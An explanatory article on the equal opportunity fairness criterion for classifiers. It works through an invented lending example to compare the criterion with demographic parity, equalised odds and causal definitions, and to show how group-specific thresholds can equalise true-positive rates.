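# Equal opportunity in classification: its definition, its link to causal fairness, and when no threshold attains it

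## Scores, thresholds and causal graphs

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the rules that determine who gets a favourable decision. It requires that people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group, such as each race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for classifiers trained on past records, in areas such as credit, employment, education and criminal justice.

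The equal opportunity test requires three facts about each person: the group, the decision and the eventual outcome. It doesn't require an account of why the groups differ. Other researchers define discrimination by its causes, and use causal graphs to determine whether a person's race or sex brought about the decision. Comparing the two approaches requires some terms from each, which a lender's loan decisions can illustrate.

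### A lender and its score

Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of two groups. Group membership is the protected attribute, A, coded 0 or 1. Applicants who would repay are qualified (Y = 1) and those who would default are unqualified (Y = 0). The lender does not know Y when it decides, so it uses a numerical score, R, computed from features such as income and credit history, to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. It picks a threshold, t, and lends to everyone whose score is above t. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call such a rule a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a companion page to the 2016 paper.

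The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability p has an expected gain of p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the two amounts were equal, the lender would break even at 50%.

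The counts below are invented. To keep them small, the score takes only three values.

| Score | Group 0, would repay | Group 0, would default | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 600 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| 500 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate, the share of a group that is qualified, is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the lender accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), where the vertical bar means "among those with". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people the lender accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

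With a common threshold of 650, only applicants who score 700 get loans. In group 0, 36 of the 60 repayers and 4 of the 40 defaulters get one, for a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%. In group 1, 16 of the 40 repayers and 6 of the 60 defaulters do, for a TPR of 40% and the same FPR. A repayer in group 1 is therefore two-thirds as likely to get a loan as one in group 0. Lowering the threshold to 550 raises the TPR to 90% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and the FPR to 40% in both.

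Plotting these pairs for every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical, gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operator characteristic", a name from signal processing). The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is above every score and nobody is accepted, to the upper right, where it is below every score and everybody is accepted. Group 0's curve passes through (10%, 60%) and (40%, 90%), and group 1's through (10%, 40%) and (40%, 80%). If a score carried no information about repayment, its curve would follow the diagonal, because each threshold would accept repayers and defaulters at equal rates.

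The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer outscores a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.825 for group 0 and 0.74 for group 1. A lower curve means that the score predicts less well for that group, as Hardt and colleagues stress about real credit scores. Group 1 also defaults more in this example, but the curve is not evidence of that, because doubling the number of defaulters at every score would change the base rate without changing the curve.

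Here a positive is always a person who would repay. Many credit models instead predict default and code it as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. The set-up also treats Y as fixed, so granting or refusing the loan cannot change whether the person would repay.

### Causal graphs

The table shows that repayers in group 1 score lower, but we can't determine why from its counts alone. A causal graph represents a hypothesis about the reason. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries statistical association between its ends or is blocked depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in between and on which variables we hold fixed.

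In the chain A → income → Y, group (A) affects income, and income affects repayment (Y). The path is open, so knowing someone's group helps predict whether they will repay. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain, here by looking only at people with the same income, blocks the path. If there is no other path between group and repayment, knowing someone's group then no longer helps predict repayment, because group affects repayment only through income.

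In a fork, such as postal code ← A → income, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Postal code predicts income here even though neither affects the other, because both depend on group membership, A. The association disappears within a single group, so conditioning on the middle variable blocks a fork too.

A collider, by contrast, blocks a path until we condition on it. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, so that the graph is income → loan ← guarantor, and suppose that income and having a guarantor are unrelated among applicants. The loan is a collider because both arrows point to it. Among people who got loans, anyone without a guarantor must have a high income, so conditioning on the loan makes income and having a guarantor related. The tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, adds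 that conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as receiving a monthly loan statement, also opens the path. This matters to lenders because their repayment records usually cover only the people they lent to.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. We write R ⊥ A | Y when the score R is independent of the group A given the outcome Y. In the lender's table, defaulters' scores have the same distribution in both groups (10%, 30% and 60%, from the top score down). The distributions differ between groups for repayers, so the score and the group are still dependent given the outcome.

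Graphs and independence connect through one rule, called d-separation: if conditioning on some set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are independent given that set. The word "every" matters. Let the score depend on income and postal code, and let group influence both:

A → income → R and A → postal code → R

Comparing applicants with equal incomes closes the first path but leaves the second open, so their scores can still differ by group.

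Two variables can be independent even when open paths connect them. An open path normally produces an association, but two open paths could carry effects of equal size and opposite sign that cancel exactly. Researchers who want to infer blocked paths from independence in the data therefore assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to the same person if one fact had been different, including all the effects of that change along the causal graph's arrows. For a refused applicant from group 1, the lender would have to ask whether it would still have refused that person if they had belonged to group 0, with the income and address they would then have had.

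### The problem in 2016

Withholding the protected attribute does not always prevent discrimination, and a lender that never sees an applicant's race can still discriminate by race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) called this approach "fairness through blindness" and listed ways in which it fails. The main one is redundant encoding, in which other features hold the same information as the missing attribute. The best-known case is redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color.

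A classifier can disadvantage an ethnic group without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour, that people from one postal code tend to default. If most people in that postal code belong to one ethnic group, loan refusals based on it will fall mostly on that group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists surnames, occupations and ZIP codes as features that can have the same effect in lending.

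The lender can sometimes delete those features as well, but many features that each reveal little about a person's group can together act as a proxy for it. *Classification* mentions that visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's sex, and that a browsing history contains many such hints. If a feature is normally distributed and its average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess of a person's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of one another within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. A model trained on all of them can make nearly the same decisions as one that had the attribute itself. Deleting proxies also removes relevant information, since many of them are legitimate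 grounds for the decision. Income, for example, is associated with race in the United States, but a lender that may not look at income knows little about who can repay.

Ignoring group membership can do harm even where no proxy for it exists. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the reverse. An employer that ignores group membership and recruits economists will get the less talented members of the first group, even if it hires from both groups in proportion, which is the second popular remedy.

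Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A decision that satisfies demographic parity carries no information about group membership, so it doesn't matter if other features redundantly encode that membership. Demographic parity also doesn't use the recorded outcome Y, so *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where that outcome is flawed or biased. Hardt and colleagues, building on an earlier paper, nevertheless rejected it on two grounds.

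The first is that parity does not ensure fairness, because it constrains how many people the lender accepts but not which ones. Our lender could approve 40 repayers from group 0 and 40 defaulters from group 1. The acceptance rate would be 40% in each group, but the TPR would be 67% in group 0 and zero in group 1. This can happen unintentionally. A lender with little past data on group 1 will choose badly there, and the resulting defaults will look like evidence against the group. Dwork and colleagues report a similar problem in recruitment, where certain firms that were audited on how many minority candidates they interviewed took less care to invite the strongest ones.

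Their second objection is that demographic parity can reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender could predict repayment without error, so that Ŷ = Y. It would accept 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, which parity forbids. If it had to accept both groups at the same rate, it would make at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, 100 from each group. At a rate of 50%, for example, it would refuse ten people in group 0 who would have repaid and lend to ten in group 1 who will default. With real scores, the loss of profit can be large. When Hardt and colleagues simulated a lender on American credit data from 2003, demographic parity left it with 69.8% of the profit it could have made without any constraint.

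The strength of this second objection depends on the outcome variable, Y. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it matches what happened. That is persuasive if Y measures repayment and people had a fair chance to repay. But if past discrimination shaped the records, a perfect predictor will reproduce that discrimination, and unequal acceptance rates may be the only visible sign of it.

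In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed still comparing groups, but only the qualified people in each. A perfect predictor passes, with a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups. The lender with a threshold of 650 fails, with rates of 60% and 40%, and so does the lender that picks repayers from one group and defaulters from the other. Hardt and colleagues deliberately defined their criterion without a causal graph, such as one with arrows from group to income and from income to repayment, because they wanted to avoid causal assumptions about particular features. The remaining questions are when equal true-positive rates can stand in for a causal criterion, such as the requirement that a person would have received the same decision in the other group, and when no acceptable threshold can make the rates equal.

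## What equal opportunity requires

Hardt and colleagues began with a stricter criterion, equalised odds, under which the decision is independent of the group once the outcome is known:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, this amounts to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The first equation makes the true-positive rates equal, and the second makes the false-positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the first, so it places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default. Hardt and colleagues proposed it for decisions in which one outcome is "advantaged", such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Because it is weaker than requiring both equations, it usually leaves the decision-maker better off than requiring both would.

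The relaxation was purely statistical, in keeping with Hardt and colleagues' wish to avoid causal assumptions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) accordingly lists equal error rates among the non-causal definitions of fairness.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which Hardt co-wrote, later described a causal analogue of equalised odds in which group membership may affect the score only through the true outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises work by Zhang and Bareinboim that traced gaps in error rates to different causal paths. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) proved that equalised odds and counterfactual fairness coincide under one kind of causal graph.

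### Equal opportunity without equalised odds

The 200 loan applicants can show how the criteria come apart. Suppose the lender now accepts everyone in group 1 who scores 600 or more. In group 0 it accepts everyone who scores 700 and two-thirds of those who score 600, chosen by lot. On average the results are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
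| Accepted, of those who would default | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Accepted, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

Equal opportunity holds because a repayer has an 80% chance of a loan in either group. Equalised odds fails on the second row, and demographic parity fails on the third.

To satisfy equalised odds as well, the lender would have to make worse decisions about group 0. It could, for example, lend to four more defaulters in that group without lending to any more repayers. It cannot lower group 1's false-positive rate to 30% while still accepting 80% of that group's repayers, because the score does not separate group 1's repayers from its defaulters well enough.

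Even then, demographic parity would fail. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times the TPR, plus the remaining share times the FPR. If the two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their acceptance rates can match only if the TPR equals the FPR, which would make the decision unrelated to who will repay.

The denominator in the first row matters because the lender wrongly refuses 12 repayers in group 0 and 8 in group 1, which is 20% of the repayers in each group but 12% of all applicants in group 0 and 8% in group 1. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, define fairness by the average burden that decisions place on each group. Equal burdens amount to demographic parity if every refusal counts as a burden, and to a variant of equal opportunity if only refusals of people who would have repaid count. The variant averages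 the burden over the whole group instead of over its repayers, so the rule in the table would fail it.

Comparing repayers only with other repayers also makes the moral assumption that they are all equally deserving. Heidari, Loi and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, relate equalised odds to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their background. Equalised odds matches Rawls's idea only if everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving. Under that assumption, someone who took a second job to keep up the payments counts the same as someone whose parents paid.

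### The version for scores

A lender may move its threshold whenever interest rates or losses change, and equal rates at the old threshold are no guarantee at the new one. Hardt and colleagues therefore also apply equalised odds to the score itself, by requiring R ⊥ A | Y. The matching requirement for equal opportunity covers only the qualified:

P(R > t | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(R > t | Y = 1, A = 1) for every t

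If qualified people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, any common threshold produces equal true-positive rates, and so does any other rule that uses the score alone.

Equality at one threshold is a weaker condition than equality at every threshold. On a different score, 50% of group 0's repayers might get 700, 30% get 600 and 20% get 500, while the shares in group 1 are 30%, 50% and 20%. A common threshold of 550 accepts 80% of the repayers in each group, but a threshold of 650 accepts 50% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. An auditor who checked only the lower threshold would miss the gap at 650.

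### Why exact equality needs a tolerance

Hardt and colleagues assumed that they knew the true rates, but a real lender has to estimate them from a limited number of past borrowers. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that exact equality may then be unattainable for arithmetical reasons. With two qualified people in one group and three in the other, the TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The rates match only if the lender accepts all the qualified people or none of them.

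If a rule accepts repayers at the same rate from both groups in a sample, the rates in the population almost certainly still differ somewhat. A sample can also show a gap when the population has none. For example, if a rule accepts exactly 80% of repayers in both groups of a large population, a sample with 60 repayers from one group and 40 from the other will show a gap of more than eight percentage points about a third of the time.

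Researchers therefore allow a tolerance, ε. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, state the condition in terms of wrongful refusals:

|P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 1)| ≤ ε

The gap in true-positive rates equals the gap in false-negative rates, because the two rates add up to 100% in each group. With a tolerance of five points, rates of 80% and 76% pass, but 80% and 74% fail.

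A small tolerance takes a lot of data to verify. Woodworth and colleagues, who apply a tolerance to both halves of equalised odds, propose a test that reports discrimination if the larger gap in the sample exceeds half the tolerance. They prove that the test can tell a rule with no gap from a rule whose gap is at least ε, with a chance of error below δ, if the sample size n satisfies

n > 16 log(32/δ) / (ε² p)

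where p is the population share of the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome. Among our lender's applicants that share is 20%. A tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of error then call for about 207,000 people. This is a cautious bound, and a smaller sample will often do, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number.

The tolerance must also apply to rates among the qualified. Woodworth and colleagues warn against measuring the gap as a share of the whole population. If the qualified members of one group make up 1% of the population, a lender could refuse all of them and stay well within a tolerance of ten percentage points.

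Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures the remaining violation differently, as the amount of information the decision carries about the group once the outcome is known. This amount is zero exactly when equalised odds holds, and Xu gives guarantees for estimating it from a finite sample.

### Who pays for a poor score

Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria by first noting that a perfect predictor always satisfies them. They add that the criteria become easier to meet as predictions improve, so a lender that wants accuracy and a regulator that wants fairness both have reason to improve predictions.

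They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to predict better. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort. It can't identify the people there who would repay, so it refuses them, and they cannot improve the score themselves. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to accept as large a share of the repayers in that group as in any other. With a poor score, it can do so only by accepting more defaulters too. The burden of bad prediction shifts from the applicants to the lender, which can pay for better data.

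We can estimate the size of this incentive from our lender's figures. Suppose a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, and count the profit on a repaid loan as 1. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy is the common threshold of 650, which earns 52 from repayers and loses 20 on defaulters, for a profit of 32. If the score predicted as well in group 1 as it does in group 0, the profit would be 40, so the better score is worth 8 to this lender.

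If the lender must equalise the true-positive rates, its highest profit with the existing score falls to about 22.7. With the better score it would still earn 40, since a common threshold of 650 would accept 60% of repayers in both groups. The better score therefore adds more than 17 to profit, over twice as much as it would without this requirement.

The same figures show that borrowers, as well as the lender, can lose under equal opportunity. The lender earns 22.7 by leaving group 1's true-positive rate at 40% and cutting group 0's from 60% to 40%. Twelve repayers in group 0 lose their loans, and nobody in group 1 gains one. Raising group 1's rate to 60% instead would earn 22, and it would be the more profitable choice if group 1 were somewhat smaller. Equal opportunity allows either choice, and it also allows the lender to refuse everybody.

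The incentive is also weak for very small groups, which may need it most, because the lender's loss from poor predictions about a group is proportional to the group's size. Hardt and colleagues note that equalised odds gives a much stronger incentive, because it requires the lender to decide as poorly about everyone as it does about the group it predicts worst.

### Loans that end in default

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equal opportunity can make it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belong to a minority. In the table above, defaulters in group 1 have a 40% chance of a loan, compared with 30% in group 0. Hardt and colleagues treat this as an expense for the lender, but a default hurts the borrower too.

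In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues (2018) model the harm as a fall in the borrower's credit score. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

If we apply those numbers to the table, the 32 repayers who get loans in group 1 gain a total of 2,400 points and the 24 defaulters lose 3,600. The average score falls by 12 points in group 1 and rises by 18 in group 0. Under the common threshold of 650, which violates equal opportunity, the average would have risen by 3 points in group 1 and 21 in group 0. The new rule gives repayers in group 1 a fairer chance but leaves their group further behind.

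Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can cause this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. The lender would then rather lend too much to the small group than turn away good customers in the large one. They also proved that equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-maximising lender would. This happens if the lender was already accepting a larger share of repayers in that group than in the other, but a smaller share of the group overall.

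Neither result means harm is likely. When Liu and colleagues simulated lending with American credit scores from 2003, equal opportunity never lowered the average score of black borrowers. Demographic parity lowered it when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned.

The objection applies once the lender's threshold falls below the borrower's break-even point, so much depends on how high the threshold was originally. A lender that requires an 86% chance of repayment, as in the earlier textbook example, turns away applicants with a 67% to 86% chance, whom a loan would help on average by Liu and colleagues' figures. Valdrighi and colleagues make the general point that if the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, a slightly lower threshold can reduce unfairness without making borrowers worse off.

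A regulator could limit false positives directly. In addition to the tolerance on wrongful refusals, Fan and colleagues cap the share of defaulters who get loans, to protect the bank. The cap applies to both groups combined, so a cap of 36% would permit the rule in the table, which has rates of 30% and 40%.

Equalised odds would remove that difference, but errors can do unequal harm even when their rates are equal. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that a wrongful refusal harms a poor applicant more than a rich one, and proposes weighting mistakes by income. The same objection applies to equal opportunity, which gives equal weight to every refused applicant who would have repaid.

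### An oblivious criterion

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the decision (or score), the outcome and the group. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the distribution is eight numbers, one for each combination, and anyone can compute them from the table. An auditor who has them can check equal opportunity without seeing the model or the applicants' files. This helps with credit scores, whose formulas companies usually keep secret.

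It also means that very different decisions can get the same result. The lender in the table refuses eight repayers in group 1. The table's eight numbers would be the same whether these repayers were a random selection or all lived in one postal code. The numbers also don't show whether the lender relied on payment records or on surnames.

Adding data on the applicants' features does not solve the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no "observational" criterion, their term for one that may also use these features, can determine in general whether group membership influenced a score in an objectionable way. Their proof reuses two cases that Hardt and colleagues constructed in 2016, which have identical statistics but different causes.

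Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They warn that satisfying equal opportunity is not a conclusive "proof of fairness", and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They offer it as a way to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the field must then investigate. For our lender, that would mean finding out why repayers in group 1 get lower scores and whether its records of who repaid are reliable.

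## How separate thresholds equalise true-positive rates

A lender whose true-positive rates differ between groups can address the difference without rebuilding its model. Hardt and colleagues leave the score as it is and give each group its own threshold, a method called post-processing because it comes after training. The lender needs past borrowers' scores, groups and outcomes to choose the thresholds, but only an applicant's score and group to apply them.

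### Choosing the thresholds

The method has four steps:

1. Pick a target true-positive rate for both groups, such as 50%.
2. In each group, look only at the people who repaid, and find the score that the target share of them exceed. That score is the group's threshold.
3. Count the repayers the lender would refuse and the defaulters it would accept at these thresholds, and add up the cost.
4. Repeat with other targets and keep the cheapest.

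Suppose the lender switches to a score that can take any value and follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10. Repayers average 60 in group 0 and 55 in group 1, while defaulters average 45 in both:

Qualified: N(60, 10²) in group 0 and N(55, 10²) in group 1

Unqualified: N(45, 10²) in both groups

With a common threshold of 60, the lender accepts half of the repayers in group 0 (TPR 0.50), because 60 is their average score. It accepts only 31% of the repayers in group 1 (TPR 0.31), because 60 is half a standard deviation above their average. The false-positive rate is 7% in both groups.

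To bring both true-positive rates to 50%, the lender lowers group 1's threshold to 55, the average score of that group's repayers. More of the group's defaulters then get loans too. A score of 55 is only one standard deviation above the defaulters' average, so group 1's false-positive rate rises from 7% to 16%.

Whether the change costs the lender money depends on how much it loses on a default. With 100 applicants from each group and the same base rates as before (60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1), the lower threshold adds about 7.7 repayers and 5.5 defaulters. The lender is better off if it counts every mistake equally, but worse off if it loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

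The target of 50% was arbitrary, so the lender tries others. If every mistake costs the same, the results per 200 applicants are:

| Target TPR | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | FPR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 55.0 | 7% | 16% | 62.2 |
| 60% | 57.5 | 52.5 | 11% | 23% | 57.9 |
| 70% | 54.8 | 49.8 | 16% | 32% | 55.6 |
| 80% | 51.6 | 46.6 | 26% | 44% | 56.4 |
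| 90% | 47.2 | 42.2 | 41% | 61% | 63.2 |

The best target true-positive rate is about 73%, with 55.5 mistakes. The two thresholds are always five points apart because repayers' scores follow bell curves of the same shape in both groups, with averages five points apart. With real scores, the distance between the thresholds would change with the target.

As the target true-positive rate goes up, the cost of the lender's mistakes falls and then rises, with only one low point. As the lender lowers its thresholds, it reaches people who are less and less likely to repay, so each additional repayer comes with more defaulters than the last. The cost is therefore a convex function of the target, and Hardt and colleagues find its minimum by ternary search. The lender compares two targets, one-third and two-thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the costlier one, and repeats.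 Twelve rounds narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

### Fixed thresholds and lotteries

When scores are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough to equalise true-positive rates. As a group's threshold rises from below its lowest score to above its highest, its true-positive rate falls from 100% to zero without jumps, so some threshold achieves any target rate. With coarse scores the rate does jump, which is why the lender in the earlier table had to draw lots among applicants who scored 600. The groups' false-positive rates may still differ, because equal opportunity doesn't constrain them.

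Equalised odds requires both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate to be equal across groups, so both groups must be at the same point on the ROC plot. With fixed thresholds, that is possible only where the groups' ROC curves meet. In the normal example, they meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. At a true-positive rate of 50%, the false-positive rate is 7% in group 0 and 16% in group 1.

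As in the earlier table, the lender has to decide less accurately about group 0. It could give loans to 12% of group 0's applicants at random, regardless of score, and apply a threshold of 61.7 to the rest. Group 0 would then have the same true-positive rate (50%) and false-positive rate (16%) as group 1.

Under the lottery, someone in group 0 with a score of 61 will probably be refused, while another member of the group with a score of 30 may get a loan. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, define cherry-picking as accepting a person while refusing a better candidate from the same group. They point out that the most accurate rule under equal opportunity never has to do this, but equalised odds makes it unavoidable unless the ROC curves intersect.

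When a lender draws lots, someone can be rejected while a person with a lower score qualifies. Hardt and colleagues limit this to people who score between two thresholds. Everyone above the upper threshold qualifies and everyone below the lower one is rejected, and the lender picks the pair of thresholds with the fewest people in between.

### The most accurate pair of thresholds

The search over targets finds the best thresholds on a given score. A lender that knew each applicant's true probability of repaying could also work out the form of the best rule.

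Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given everything the lender knows about them, including their group. Accepting the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p. Accepting rather than refusing therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Without a fairness requirement, the lender accepts when this change is negative, that is, when p is above 1/2.

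Accepting an applicant also raises the true-positive rate of their group. The size of this effect depends on how many qualified people the group has. Write

q₀ = P(Y = 1, A = 0) and q₁ = P(Y = 1, A = 1)

for the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of each group. In a population of N applicants, group 0 has Nq₀ qualified members, so accepting one more person from it raises its expected true-positive rate by p/(Nq₀).

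Suppose that group 0 has the higher true-positive rate without a fairness requirement. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, puts a price on the gap, and the lender minimises

error rate + λ (TPR₀ − TPR₁)

Accepting an applicant changes this total, multiplied by N, by

1 − 2p + λp/q₀ in group 0

1 − 2p − λp/q₁ in group 1

The lender should accept whenever the change is negative. Rearranging gives

p > 1/(2 − λ/q₀) in group 0

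p > 1/(2 + λ/q₁) in group 1

The signs are opposite because accepting people from group 0 widens the gap and accepting people from group 1 narrows it. The lender raises λ from zero until the true-positive rates are equal. The lender never needs to raise λ beyond q₀, since at that point applicants from group 0 would need a probability above 100% to get a loan, so none of them would get one.

No other rule with equal true-positive rates can make fewer mistakes. Any such rule has a gap of zero, so the total that the lender minimised equals that rule's error rate, and the lender's rule already has the lowest total.

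In the normal example, q₀ is 0.3 and q₁ is 0.2. Raising λ has these effects:

| λ | Probability needed, group 0 | Probability needed, group 1 | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 | Mistakes per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 85% | 54% | 51.3 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 44% | 82% | 62% | 51.9 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 77% | 69% | 53.5 |
| 0.137 | 65% | 37% | 73% | 73% | 55.5 |

The last row is the same rule as the one from the search over targets. A probability of 65% corresponds to a score of about 53.8 in group 0, and 37% to about 48.8 in group 1. Equal opportunity adds about four mistakes per 200 applicants.

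The rows in between give the best rules for a lender that will accept some gap. With λ at 0.1, the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 8, with about half of the extra mistakes that full equality requires. Closing the last few points adds the most mistakes per point because the lender has to overrule predictions it is more certain of.

If a default costs c times what a repaid loan earns, the same steps give thresholds of c/(1 + c − λ/q₀) and c/(1 + c + λ/q₁). When λ is zero, both equal c/(1 + c). With c = 6, this is the earlier textbook lender's threshold of 6/7.

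Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the best rule depends only on the true probability and the group, but they gave no formula for the thresholds. In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived a formula that matches the rule above. They write θ for the multiplier and attach the minus sign to group 1, so their θ is positive when group 1 starts with the higher true-positive rate.

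Chzhen and colleagues' proof makes two assumptions about the true probabilities. The first is that, within each group, no single probability between 0 and 1 belongs to a sizeable share of people, so a small change in the threshold never changes many decisions at once. They use this continuity assumption to show that some θ makes the rates equal. The second is that each group contains some people who are at least 50% likely to be qualified, which they use to show that this θ lies between −2 and 2. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with a tolerance and narrows the range, with a limit equal to the larger of q₀ and q₁.

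### Estimating the thresholds

A real lender has to estimate p. Chzhen and colleagues do this with records of past borrowers, and then choose θ with a second set of people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This works because a person with a 70% chance of repaying can count as 0.7 of a repayer. Adding up these fractions among the people accepted, and dividing by their sum over the whole group, estimates the group's true-positive rate:

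TPR = (sum of p over accepted members) / (sum of p over all members)

A lender can therefore use recent applicants, who outnumber borrowers with a finished repayment record. Chzhen and colleagues prove that as both sets of data grow, the expected gap shrinks to zero and the error rate approaches the best possible under equal opportunity. The proof requires the estimates of p to converge on the truth in each group. If the model keeps underrating one group's repayers, the fractions, and therefore the thresholds, will be wrong.

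The choice of method matters on small datasets. Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with the 2016 method on five benchmarks, starting from the same models. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, a linear logistic regression was 76% accurate, with a gap of 16 percentage points in true-positive rates. The 2016 method lowered accuracy to 67% and left a gap of 18 points on new data. Chzhen and colleagues' method reduced the gap to 6 points, with 74% accuracy.

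Hardt and colleagues give a guarantee for imperfect scores. Let R* be the true probability of being qualified and R the lender's score. They compare the shares of people that R and R* place above each threshold, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. The distance between the two scores, written d_K(R, R*), is the largest difference across all these comparisons. If R places 52% of group 1's repayers above some threshold and R* places 50% above it, the distance is at least 0.02.

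Their theorem covers any loss ℓ, the cost of a decision given the outcome, that stays within fixed bounds. It says that the lender can derive from R a rule Ŷ that satisfies equal opportunity and for which

E ℓ(Ŷ, Y) ≤ E ℓ(Y*, Y) + 2√2 · d_K(R, R*)

Here E is the average over all applicants and Y* is the best rule that satisfies equal opportunity. The lender's average loss exceeds that of Y* by at most about 2.8 times the distance. With a distance of 0.02 and a loss of 1 per mistake, the lender makes at most 5.7 extra mistakes per 100 applicants. The same bound holds for equalised odds.

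The bound supports training the most accurate model possible and dealing with fairness afterwards. But the lender does not know R*, so it cannot calculate the distance. The bound is also relative to the best fair rule, which may itself be poor. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the lender can no longer improve its features or collect more data.

Post-processing may also do badly when the score is far from R*. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which a model that learns accuracy and fairness together beats one corrected afterwards. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) checked whether such cases occur in practice. They trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, some with standard methods and others with methods that build fairness into the data or the training. They took the most accurate model, regardless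 of its fairness, and set a separate threshold for each group. At every level of fairness, the result was at least as accurate as any other model.

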